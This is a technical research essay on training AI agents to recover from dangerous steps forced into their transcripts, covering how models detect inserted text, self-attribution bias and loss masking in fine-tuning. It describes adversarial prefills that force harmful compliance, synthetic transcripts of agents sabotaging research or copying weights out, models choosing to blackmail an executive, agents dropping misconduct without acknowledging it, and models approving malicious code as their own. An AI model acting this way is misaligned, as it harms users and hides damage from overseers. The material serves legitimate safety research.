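The results are reported as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio is the factor by which a change multiplies those odds. A detection rate of 20%, for example, corresponds to odds of 0.25. The ratio of 4.73 for Opus 4.5 would raise those odds to 0.25 × 4.73 = 1.18, which is a detection rate of 54%. The ratio of 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 would raise a detection rate of 10% to 72%, about seven times as high.

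The ratios come from a logistic regression, which treats the logarithm of the odds as a sum of effects. If *p* is the probability that the model detects the insertion:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{opposing} + \beta_2\,\text{foreign} + \beta_3\,(\text{opposing}\times\text{foreign}) + \beta_4\,\text{method}$$

"Opposing" is 1 if the text argues against the model's preference, "foreign" is 1 if another model reworded it, and "method" is how it was inserted. Raising *e* to the power of a coefficient gives the odds ratio. A second regression models resistance the same way.

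| Model | Foreign voice, detection | Opposing content, detection | Foreign voice, resistance | Opposing content, resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.73 | 1.74 | 1.60 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.73 | 1.77 | 1.13 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.72 | 0.71 | 6.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.99 | 3.72 | 0.61 | 13.5 |

The three Claude models were much more likely to detect inserted text when it was in a foreign voice, and its content mattered less. Voice made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash. Because of the interaction term, the voice ratios in the table apply only to text that agrees with the model. For opposing text, which is closer to a dangerous prefix, the coefficients give voice ratios of about 4.2, 4.6 and 16 for the Claude models and 1.0 for Gemini 3 Flash.

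Resistance depended instead on the content, with opposing content multiplying the odds of resistance by between 6.5 and 32 across all eight models. Part of this effect is built into the measure, because when the text argues for the model's usual answer, resisting means giving a different answer, and the researchers had chosen questions on which the model never did. The more informative result is that foreign wording had almost no effect on resistance in the pooled data (coefficient −0.04, odds ratio 0.96, with an interval that included no effect).

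The pooled figure doesn't show how the models differed. Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash resisted less when the text was in a style unlike their own. Gemini 3 Flash's resistance fell by 21 percentage points when GPT-4o-mini had reworded the answer openings. Opus 4.5 appears to resist such text more, but its ratio falls from 1.60 to about 1.07 when the regression accounts for some questions being easier to resist on than others. The researchers trust the second estimate more.

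The voice affected Gemini's behaviour but not its answers about authorship. In recovery training, a trainer therefore can't assume that a model will treat foreign prefixes like its own text just because it fails to detect them.

More extreme rewrites gave similar results. Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote the insertions in pirate dialect, in capital letters with many exclamation marks, or in babyish internet slang. Gemma 3 27B, which had seemed unable to detect any insertions, denied writing 96% of those in internet slang but only 1% of those in capitals. DeepSeek V3 denied writing 7.5% of those in slang and none in the other two styles. These styles may also have led the models to play a role, which makes the rates hard to compare with the others. Still, Gemma can surely detect that a text is all in capitals. It did not treat this as evidence that someone else had written the text, but a reward could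 teach it to stop when it sees capitals.

### Insertions that imitate the model

The voice effect suggests that a better imitation would be harder to detect. Wang and colleagues tested this by showing each model five of its own ordinary answers before asking it to write the insertion. For Opus 4.5, detection fell from 34% to 6% for inserted reasoning, from 35% to 0% for answer openings and from 9% to 0% for complete earlier answers. For Sonnet 4.5, it fell from 89% to 4% for inserted reasoning and from 66% to 3% for answer openings. Resistance also fell, but by less.

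The same model wrote the insertions both times, so the improvement came from matching the style it uses in that situation. This is relevant to using imitation as a remedy, but the test shows only that the models stopped reporting the difference, and Gemini 3 Flash's behaviour varied with differences in style that it didn't report.

### When the content matters more

A preference for indie games gives a model little reason to resist, so Wang and colleagues also assembled 331 higher-stakes questions about moral judgments and about statements on topics such as seeking power or deceiving people. Opus 4.5 resisted 86.8% of the opposing inserted reasoning on these questions, compared with 48.7% on the earlier questions, and Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 30.1% to 66.3%. But Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy at detecting inserted reasoning fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, close to chance.

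The models also resisted more abruptly on the high-stakes questions. In the low-stakes experiment, 63% of Opus 4.5's resisting continuations contained a mild turn such as "actually" or "on reflection", and 5% an abrupt one such as "wait". On the high-stakes questions, abrupt turns rose to 16%, and to 33% after inserted reasoning. Almost none of the 493 resisting continuations disowned the inserted text. In one case, the inserted answer was that waking a niece for school was immoral. Opus 4.5 treated this as its own mistake, reversing the answer and adding that it had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree".

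That is what a trainer wants from a recovering agent. It also fits another result from the low-stakes questions. The more consistently Opus 4.5 preferred an option, the more it resisted text against that option, while its detection rate stayed about the same. In these experiments, resistance seems to depend mainly on how firmly the model rejects the content. Such resistance is less helpful in the case of the mistaken directory, because the agent sees nothing to reject.

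### Agents that disown their record

In the experiments closest to recovery training, Wang and colleagues used 500 synthetic transcripts in which an agent seriously misbehaves, such as by sabotaging research or copying a model's weights out of the company. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked them for realism. The researchers cut each transcript late in the episode, just before a message that showed misconduct, and had the tested model continue.

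Recent models mostly avoided further misconduct, GPT-5.2 in about 94% of cases and Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, compared with 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. But they seldom acknowledged the actions attributed to them in the transcript. Opus 4.5 did so most often, in about 48% of cases, and most models did so in fewer than 10%. If an agent drops a dangerous plan without saying so, the user may never learn about the damage already done.

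When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the transcripts. It may have recognised foreign writing, or it may have disowned anything it disapproved of. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because every transcript was both foreign and misaligned. It had no on-policy control, since the researchers couldn't readily get the models to commit such acts themselves. Like recovery training, the test lacks dangerous text in the model's own words.

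As a control, the researchers used harmless tasks, where a model's own transcripts are easy to collect. Six models produced transcripts of software repairs from SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, and of simulated agent tasks and everyday chats. The models then judged which transcripts were theirs, and their answers to the basic question were scored by balanced accuracy.

| Model | Software repairs | Agent tasks | Chats |
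|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 50.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 73.0% | 74.0% |

Neither model recognised its own work in all three settings. Prompt wording changed the results unpredictably here too. Asking Opus 4.5 to reason first had helped a lot with preferences, but it reduced the model's score on software repairs to 52.2%.

One misleading cue was whether a software repair had succeeded. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to identify a repair as their own if it worked. Gemini identified a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its own and wrote that it remembered "the whole thinking process". Claude Opus 4.6 instead labeled almost every software transcript as not its own, including most of its own successes. Another cue was the markup that the Inspect software added to reloaded messages. Leaving it in shifted Opus 4.5's attribution rate by 24 percentage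 points on chats and by 8.5 points in the opposite direction on software repairs.

The effect of success could reduce the authorship confound. A dangerous prefix usually contains a blunder. If a policy that had learned to stop on text it didn't write also tended to treat blunders as someone else's, it might stop after its own blunders too. Nobody has tested this, and it wouldn't help when a dangerous step looks like competent work.

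### Rarely without being asked

All of these detection rates depend on asking the model about authorship. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues took 198 conversations and replaced one assistant turn in each with text from other sources. They asked 14 models to rate how likely it was that the turn came from a different source than the other assistant turns. Claude Opus 4.6 rated a random replaced turn higher than a random original one with probability 0.80, where guessing would give 0.50. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.34, so it tended to rate the original turns higher.

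The tested models wrote none of the original conversations, so the score measures how sensitive they are to a mismatch between turns, not how well they recognize their own writing. It mattered little which model supplied the replacement. Several of the tested models treated replacements as slightly more suspicious when a model had paraphrased them or written them in imitation of another model's style. Imitation can leave its own traces, which was not the case in the experiment where each model copied its own answers.

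When the researchers asked the models only to continue the conversation, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its continuations. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, the researchers had replaced an assistant turn with one about a programming tool. When asked, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a 100% chance that this turn was inserted. But when it continued the same conversation as the assistant, it ignored the turn and talked about the user's anger.

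In another conversation, a formal reply full of lists had replaced a casual one, and Sonnet 4 continued in the formal style. This copying matters for dangers that build up slowly, because if a policy picks up the style of a forced prefix, the text it adds may also look foreign.

### What the model was about to say

Besides judging style, a model might detect inserted text by comparing it with what it was about to say. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Claude models to read a sentence and say the first word that came to mind, but forced the reply to be a random word such as "bread". Lindsey then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically said it was an accident.

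To find out what this answer depended on, Lindsey altered the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads. He added the pattern for "bread" while the model was processing the original sentence, before the forced reply. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word did not have this effect, nor did adding the "bread" pattern after the reply. The model's answer therefore depended on a record of what it had been likely to write, as well as on the visible text.

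The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in other Claude models, and Lindsey calls such abilities highly unreliable. A random word is also a much cruder insertion than a plausible step in an agent's work. But the result suggests that a prefix could seem foreign even if it imitated the policy's style perfectly, because the policy was not heading towards that decision.

A language model's activations at each point depend only on its parameters and the text so far. If a trainer reloads an episode that the current policy wrote, word for word and with the same context, the activations are the same as when the policy wrote it, apart from small numerical differences. The model therefore cannot tell from style or its earlier inclinations that the trainer inserted the text. An improbable decision in the episode doesn't reveal the insertion either, because it was just as improbable when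 the policy made it.

Smaller edits are harder to notice than a random word. In one set of tests, researchers told two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT OSS 120B, that their reasoning might have been altered, then deleted random words from it or inserted them. The models reported even large changes less than half the time. When another model reworded a single sentence, neither could identify it better than chance. When the researchers replaced a sentence with "I'm a pirate!", R1 reported tampering in 42% of cases and GPT OSS in 1.4%. R1 also raised false alarms when it was confused. With unaltered reasoning, it normally reported tampering in 0.1% of cases, but this rose to 20% when it was trying to give wrong answers on purpose and sometimes lost track of which one to give.

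### Disowning harm or disowning foreign text?

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, gave ten open-weight models harmful requests and forced each reply to begin as if the model were complying. They then asked the models Lindsey's question and compared how often the models said they had intended these replies with how often they said so about their ordinary replies. The main analysis covers the requests for which the forced opening changed whether the model refused.

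On average, the models labeled 25.3% of the forced replies as intended. Qwen3-14B had the largest difference in this rate between ordinary and forced replies, 74.1 percentage points, but still labeled 12.7% of the forced ones as intended. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters either showed little difference or labeled forced replies as intended more often than ordinary ones.

The ordinary and forced replies differ in content as well as authorship, since one set mostly refuses and the other mostly complies. Much of the apparent recognition was a reaction to this content. When Llama models disowned a reply, they most often cited their policies, while Gemma models most often cited a failure of their safety systems. Nguyen and colleagues then altered six models so they could no longer represent the direction in their activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and drives refusals.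 In all six, the difference between forced and ordinary replies shrank to within 6 percentage points of zero.

The effect isn't entirely specific to the refusal direction. Removing a random direction also reduced the difference in the four smaller models, and in Qwen3-14B it did so about as much as removing the refusal direction. In Gemma-3-27B, though, removing a random direction left a difference of 17.6 points, compared with 2.4 after removing the refusal direction.

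When Nguyen and colleagues forced the models to begin with harmless text unrelated to the request, the Qwen models no longer distinguished forced replies from ordinary ones, while the two Gemma models tested distinguished them at least as well as before. Gemma may have noticed only that the text was off-topic, but harmful content can't explain its answers. The models' answers also depended on how the question was worded. When asked whether anyone had tampered with their response, the larger Qwen models almost always said no, even after forced replies that they had just said were unintended.

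Nguyen and colleagues also trained nine models to claim ordinary replies as their own and disown forced ones, using supervised examples, preference pairs or rewards. All the models with 8 billion parameters or more got better at this, including on requests held out from training, but the improvement did not carry over to the question about tampering. Most of the models also became more likely to go along with a harmful opening, by as much as 28.6 percentage points in Gemma-3-27B. The researchers suggest this happened because a model uses the same parameters to answer the question and to continue the forced text, so training one behavior also changes the other. Rewarding an agent for reporting foreign prefixes could therefore improve its reports but make it worse at recovering from those prefixes.

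### From an available cue to a learned one

The experiments by Wang and colleagues show that several Claude models can detect a cue to authorship, as can some other models when the style is strange enough. The researchers trained no models, so the experiments don't establish that recovery training would make a policy depend on this cue. They also don't show how models behave before any relevant training. Lindsey notes that training has made Claude models resilient to prefills and reasonably good at turning away from out-of-character text.

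In the restyling results, wording unlike their own changed what Claude models said about authorship far more than whether they resisted, and the models resisted objectionable content without suspecting that it had been inserted. This gives some reason for optimism about recovery training, which could build on that resistance.

But it could also create a new dependence on style. Style had a weak effect on resistance in the tested models, but this doesn't show what a policy would learn from many episodes that pair foreign wording with danger.

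The restyling procedure would work well for a paired test of recovery before and after such training. If the odds ratio of recovery for a foreign voice on dangerous prefixes was near 1 before training and well above 1 afterward, the policy would have learned to use the voice as a cue.

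## Do models correct foreign mistakes more readily than their own?

Recovery training reinforces whichever of the policy's existing tendencies lead to recovery. If the policy already tends to correct foreign text, that tendency will grow early in training. Tests on foreign prefixes will then overstate how well the policy recovers from its own mistakes.

A simple calculation shows how large the overstatement could be. Suppose a policy stops after a dangerous foreign prefix if it reacts to the foreign text, with probability *a*, or if it recognises the danger, with independent probability *b*. After a prefix it wrote itself, only recognising the danger can make it stop:

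$$r_{\text{foreign}} = 1-(1-a)(1-b), \qquad r_{\text{own}} = b$$

Training on foreign prefixes pushes *r*<sub>foreign</sub> up. If it does so by adjusting the log-odds of *a* and *b* separately, the slopes are:

$$\frac{\partial r_{\text{foreign}}}{\partial\,\mathrm{logit}(a)} = a(1-a)(1-b), \qquad \frac{\partial r_{\text{foreign}}}{\partial\,\mathrm{logit}(b)} = b(1-b)(1-a)$$

The ratio of the two slopes is *a*/*b*. A policy that starts with *a* at 30% and *b* at 10% strengthens its reaction to foreign text three times as fast as its recognition of danger. The table shows the result of following these slopes until the policy recovers from 95% of foreign prefixes. Both rows start with *b* at 10%.

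| Reaction to foreign text before training | Reaction to foreign text after | Recovery from foreign prefixes after | Recovery from own mistakes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94% | 95% | 20% |
| 1% | 1% | 95% | 95% |

The trainer's test score is the same in both rows. The starting rates are invented, and a real policy doesn't keep its reactions this separate. But the result depends heavily on how the policy treats foreign text before training.

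### Authorship, turn and fit

A foreign mistake can differ from a model's own in who wrote it (authorship), whose turn it appears in (turn), and how naturally it follows from the text before it (fit). In the running example, the agent's record describes the database directory as old test data. A trainer, rather than the model, may have written that sentence. It could appear in the user's message instead of the agent's turn. It could also follow a directory listing that shows the files changed a minute ago, which would make it a poor fit.

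Many experiments change two of these factors at once. In recovery training, both forced prefixes and prefixes the agent wrote itself appear in the agent's turn, so any difference in how readily the agent corrects them must come from authorship, fit, or both.

### Sentences that don't fit the reasoning around them

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) edited the reasoning of models that were heading toward a harmful action. In the main scenario, an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that an executive who is having an affair will wipe it at 5 p.m. Some models decide to blackmail him. The researchers inserted a sentence that might deter them, such as an expression of doubt or a question about ethics, and let the model continue. They did the same in a scenario about whistleblowing.

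The sentences came from four sources. The researchers wrote some by hand and took some from another model's reasoning and from the same model's reasoning in other runs. For the fourth source, they had the model generate many next sentences at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning. These resampled sentences are on-policy because the model could plausibly have written them there.

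The researchers then compared how often the model went on to blackmail someone or blow the whistle with and without the insertion. Sentences from the first three sources had almost no effect. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour. The researchers inserted the sentences at the five most influential points in each piece of reasoning, but inserting them at random points gave a similar pattern.

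They also classified what happened in the text right around the insertion:

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, other run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

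In the blackmail scenario, models ignored the off-policy sentences more than twice as often as the resampled ones. But they changed their plans almost equally often after both kinds, so ignoring the sentences can't fully explain why the final outcomes differed so much. A changed plan can still be harmful. In one example, a handwritten question about whether the model's approach was right made it stop thinking about the executive's passcode and consider using his affair against him instead.

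Sentences written by the same model did no better than handwritten ones, which suggests that fit mattered more than authorship. High probability wasn't enough either, since sentences composed by an agent that could see token probabilities still worked less well than resampled ones, possibly because resampled sentences respond to the idea at hand. For example, after a far-fetched thought about getting the passcode through the executive's lover, the model's own next sentence was "However, that's speculative."

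In this experiment, the inserted sentences were good and the plan was bad, so a model that overrode them went back to doing harm. In recovery training, the inserted step is bad, so a policy that overrode it this easily would score well on recovery. However, when a single sentence is inserted into the model's own reasoning, the surrounding text also influences what the model does next. If the prefix is entirely foreign, the policy has no plan of its own to go back to.

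The pattern also varies by domain. On math problems, models ignored 9.2% of handwritten sentences but 32.3% of resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

Longer passages can also influence a model after their original context is removed. In another experiment, a version of DeepSeek R1 answered multiple-choice questions that included a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. The researchers chose 40 pieces of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They placed the first part of each under the same question without the hint and sampled 100 continuations. The more of the reasoning the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer. The text was the model's own and each step was only slightly biased, so the model seldom found anything to correct. This resembles training on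 a prefix that a policy wrote under a reckless instruction that the trainer then removed.

### The same error in the user's turn

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, studied the effect of turn. In the simplest case, the user asks for 1 + 1 and the answer "3" appears either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. Tsui measured how often the model still arrived at the correct answer and defined the self-correction blind spot as:

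$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's turn}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's turn}}$$

On school mathematics problems, models without special training in reasoning averaged 88.1% when the error was in the user's turn and 18.3% when it was in their own. Those averages give a blind spot of 1 − 0.183/0.881, or 79%. Across 14 such models and three sets of problems, the average blind spot was 64.5%.

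Tsui inserted the errors in both conditions (those in the school problems came from GPT-4.1, for example), so the experiment changed which turn the error appeared in while keeping its source the same. It therefore doesn't show that models correct other people's mistakes more readily than their own, and Tsui limits the claim to conversational role for this reason. For recovery training, the more relevant result is that these models usually failed to correct foreign errors in their own turn, which suggests that they had no strong reaction to foreign text as such.

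Some of the gap may exist because the inserted answer looks finished. In the 1 + 1 example, the model ended its turn. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Models trained to reason at length, which often write such words themselves, had a small or negative blind spot. Agents that reason before they act may therefore show little of this effect.

Tsui also took real errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in the user's turn. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 88.1% for inserted errors, because the problems were different and the models had already missed these errors once. Still, the difference suggests another reason why models can seem better at recovering from foreign mistakes. Models tend to make mistakes they can't recognise, while a trainer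 or another model can insert mistakes that are easy for them to recognise. An agent might therefore recover more often from foreign prefixes even if it doesn't react to their style.

### Leniency towards the model's own work

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code and other actions for correctness or risk. They varied whether the action appeared in the user's message or in the model's own turn, and whether the model itself or someone else had produced it. If a model rated the same action more favourably in its own turn, they counted this as self-attribution bias.

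The bias was strongest when the model had actually produced the action, and it was often absent when another model had. The researchers measured this for code with the AUROC, which is the probability that a rater scores a random working patch above a random failing one. GPT-5's AUROC on its own patches was 0.99 when they appeared in the user's message, 0.92 when they appeared in its previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated a patch in the same reply. Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC on GPT-5's patches was 0.99 even when they appeared in Claude's own turn. Comparisons between many other pairs of models also showed that the bias was concentrated on each model's own work.

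Most of GPT-5's extra leniency went to patches that failed. GPT-5 recognised the same failures when they appeared in the user's message, so ignorance can't explain the leniency. Merely telling a model that it had written a patch typically changed its rating by less than half a point on the ten-point scale. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias.

The consequences could be serious for an agent that checks its own actions. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve code in which they had followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 when it saw the action fresh, but at 0 when the leak was presented as its own action. Changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

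Of these experiments, this one is closest to the comparison that matters for recovery training, because it varies authorship while keeping the action in the model's turn. It suggests that a policy may judge a foreign deletion command accurately and still excuse its own. But the experiment measured ratings, and an agent may run a command even if it rates it as risky. The results for foreign text were also mixed. When models rated essays they hadn't written, placing an essay in their own turn made Claude 3.5 Haiku 0.74 points more lenient on average and Gemma 3 27B 2.42 points more critical.

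### How firmly models continue their own text

The way models continue a text also depends on authorship, turn and fit, as *From Simulation to Enaction* shows by measuring entropy. The entropy of a model's next-token probabilities is the average surprise it expects from the next token. It is zero when the model is certain and higher when many continuations are plausible:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

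The researchers gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct its own answers to 20 questions and four other models' answers to the same questions. Entropy was lower on Llama's own answers than on the others, and lower on text in the assistant's turn than in the user's. Each effect appeared without the other. In a wider comparison, the entropy gap between a model's own text and other text was near zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models with about 70 billion. OLMo-3 32B has released checkpoints from each stage of training, and its base model showed no such gap. The gap appeared in the assistant's turn after supervised training, and reinforcement learning then widened it.

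Entropy depended on how well the text matched what the model was likely to say, even when the model had written that text itself. The researchers asked Llama to describe haggis and saved the first few words of its answer. They then placed those words after a request to think of any food, to which Llama would usually have answered with a different food. Its continuation had higher entropy than when the same words followed the request about haggis. The result was the same for all eight topics tested, including sports and philosophers.

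Higher entropy leaves more probability for other continuations, so a policy may depart more easily from a foreign or ill-fitting prefix. But entropy doesn't indicate whether the change will be a correction. A less certain agent could drop the deletion command or choose another directory to delete.

### Overriding misconduct and following mistakes

As the previous section described, recent models mostly refused to continue sabotage and similar acts that inserted transcripts attributed to them. When a conversation had the assistant boasting of identity theft, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped and denied that it would say such things. These results seem at first to support the view that models override foreign text. But continuing misconduct is a different behaviour from starting it, and Anthropic assessed the two under separate headings in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, including one on whether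 the model would continue its own attempts to copy itself elsewhere. Wang and colleagues warn that if models recognise the inserted turns, such tests may lead developers to overestimate how well the models behave.

Models seldom resist other kinds of inserted text. They leave arithmetic errors uncorrected when the errors are inserted into their own turn, and DeepSeek R1 adopted the bias in reasoning it had produced under a hint. Flawed reasoning from a weaker model can also mislead a stronger one.

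These results conflict less if models mainly return to what they would have done anyway. The blackmailing models had a plan, and a stray doubt didn't change it. Recent models are firmly disposed against sabotage, so they abandon it even when a transcript has already started it. When a model has no firm plan or preference, or can't see the mistake, it tends to go along with the text. This would also explain why rewording the insertions in a foreign voice barely changed how often models resisted them.

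If so, the head start in the calculation above comes more from steps that the policy's own reasoning wouldn't have led to than from the foreign style. It should be largest for flagrant misconduct with no lead-up, such as when an agent decides to wipe a server for no reason. When the policy itself does something like that, its earlier reasoning will usually have made the step seem sensible, and it may also judge the step more leniently because the step is its own. The head start should be smaller for the mistaken directory, where a careful search leads up to the command.

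## What does masking the loss on forced tokens fix?

Loss masking excludes selected tokens from the training loss, but the model still reads them as context. If a trainer forces an agent's transcript to include a command that deletes the production database, masking keeps training from rewarding the policy for writing that command, but the policy can still react to the fact that someone else wrote it.

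### Why forced tokens don't belong in the gradient

Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's parameters *θ* to raise the average reward. In an ordinary episode the policy samples every token, so the average reward is a sum over all the texts it might write:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(y)$$

The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Applying this to each text gives the policy-gradient formula:

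$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Each term makes one token more probable in proportion to the reward. Trainers usually replace the reward with the advantage *A*, which makes the estimate less noisy.

Now suppose the trainer takes the first *ℓ* tokens from another source *q*, such as a person or a different model. The probability of the episode becomes:

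$$q(y_{\le \ell} \mid x)\prod_{t=\ell+1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Changing *θ* has no effect on *q*, so the forced tokens drop out of the gradient and the sum starts after the prefix. For a group of *G* rollouts that contain *N* generated tokens in total, the trainer maximises the following, treating the advantages as constants:

$$J_{\text{mask}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t=\ell+1}^{T_i} \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

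The mask is therefore part of the correct gradient for this kind of training. The same reasoning applies to command output, which the policy doesn't sample either. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) sum the loss only over tokens after the prefix, and Setlur and colleagues always mask their prefixes.

Without the mask, the loss includes a term for each forced token. If the reward is 1 when the policy recovers and 0 when it doesn't, the average weight on these terms is the policy's recovery rate. For a policy that recovers 95% of the time, the tokens of the deletion command would be reinforced with an average weight of 0.95. Training would therefore encourage the mistake more strongly as the policy got better at recovering from it.

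### Supervised training always reinforces an unmasked mistake

Supervised training has no failed rollouts to offset this push. In *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out that supervised training treats every token of a demonstration as if its advantage were 1. If a demonstration shows an agent writing the deletion command and then backing out, unmasked training makes both steps more likely.

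The push is stronger for surprising tokens. A model scores each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 − *π*, where *π* is the token's probability. At 0.3 nats of surprise, the rate assumed earlier for the policy's own wording, a token has a probability of 74% and gets a push of 0.26. At 1.5 nats, the rate assumed for foreign wording, the probability is 22% and the push is 0.78. Without a mask, a foreign prefix would train the policy to copy another writer's style as well as the mistake.

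Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking*, tested masking the loss on an agent's wrong steps. They first trained Llama 2 7B on half of their expert episodes and had it attempt the remaining tasks. A larger model, Qwen1.5-110B, checked each action. When it found an error, it wrote a first-person reflection and a corrected action, and the episode continued from there. This produced 708 successful episodes with corrections. They then retrained the original Llama model on these and the same half of the expert episodes, leaving the wrong steps out of the loss.

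The table shows the average reward with and without the mask in a simulated web shop (WebShop), household tasks (ALFWorld) and science experiments (SciWorld). Tests are labeled "familiar" if they resemble the training tasks and "new" otherwise.

| Test | Wrong steps masked | No mask |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.618 | 0.595 |
| ALFWorld, familiar | 0.716 | 0.816 |
| ALFWorld, new | 0.719 | 0.719 |
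| SciWorld, familiar | 0.664 | 0.620 |
| SciWorld, new | 0.660 | 0.576 |

The paper gives the overall averages as 0.672 with the mask and 0.665 without, but the five masked scores average 0.675. Either way, the benefit is small. One reason may be that the corrected episodes made up only about a fifth of the training set, and most of their steps were presumably correct. On the 140 familiar ALFWorld tasks, the unmasked agent solved about 14 more than the masked one. Chen and colleagues suggest that ALFWorld tolerates wrong actions, so an agent that has learned some of them explores more widely. That kind of exploration could do serious damage if the agent had access to a production database.

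The experiment measured rewards rather than how often the agents repeated the masked mistakes, so it tests the mask's main purpose only indirectly. Also, a version of the same model made the mistakes and a different model wrote the corrections, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement in recovery training.

### When the prefix gradient cancels within a group

In reinforcement learning, leaving out the mask is sometimes harmless at first. Suppose four rollouts start from the same dangerous prefix, and two recover while two delete the database. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used training method, divides each rollout's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

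Each prefix token has the same text before it in all four rollouts, so its log-probability has the same gradient in each. The only thing that differs is the weight. If the trainer divides the whole group's loss by its total number of tokens (token-level normalisation), the weight on a prefix token is proportional to the sum of the advantages:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i = 0$$

The prefix gradient cancels exactly, with or without a mask. But some versions of GRPO divide each rollout's loss by that rollout's own length before averaging. In the unmasked case, this length *T*<sub>*i*</sub> includes the prefix. If the two recoveries are 200 tokens long and the two failures 600, the weight is:

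$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{T_i} = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{200}+\frac{1}{200}-\frac{1}{600}-\frac{1}{600}\right) \approx +0.0017$$

Training now makes the dangerous prefix more likely. These lengths are plausible, because an agent that recovers can report the problem and stop, while one that deletes the database carries on with the task. The effect is not negligible, because each token of the dangerous prefix gets a larger weight than a token that appears in only one of the two recoveries, which gets 1/(4 × 200), or 0.00125. If the recoveries were 600 tokens long and the failures 200, the weight would be −0.0017 and training would make the prefix less likely. Without a mask, whether training makes the prefix more or less likely therefore depends on which outcome takes more tokens.

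The cancellation also requires every rollout in the group to share the prefix. Suppose only one rollout in a group of eight starts with a dangerous prefix. If that rollout recovers and three of the others succeed, half the group has succeeded, and the prefixed rollout has an advantage of +1. No other rollout contains the prefix, so nothing offsets the update that makes the policy more likely to write it.

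### Clipping and the KL penalty

Trainers often use a batch of rollouts for several updates. After the first update, the policy differs from *π*<sub>old</sub>, the version that generated the batch. GRPO and the older method PPO (proximal policy optimisation) therefore multiply each token's weight by *r*, the ratio of its current probability to its probability under *π*<sub>old</sub>. They also clip the objective, which removes a token's gradient once its probability has moved far enough in the direction its advantage favours. With the common clipping range of 0.2, this happens when *r* is above 1.2 for tokens with a positive advantage and below 0.8 for tokens with a negative one.

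A shared prefix token has the same ratio in all four rollouts. While that ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2, the token's weights still add up to zero under token-level normalisation. But training on the continuations can also change the prefix's probability, because the policy uses the same parameters for both. If the ratio falls to 0.7, clipping removes the two negative terms and leaves the two positive ones, so the next update pushes the token's probability back up. If the ratio rises to 1.3, only the negative terms remain, and they push the probability down.

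Clipping thus pulls the prefix back towards its old probability. This is undesirable if training the policy to recover has started to make it less likely to write the deletion command.

Many trainers also add a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually the model from before training. (KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ.) The penalty doesn't depend on the advantages, so it doesn't cancel within a group. A common way to estimate it uses only the token that is actually in the text and gives that token a weight of:

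$$\beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1\right)$$

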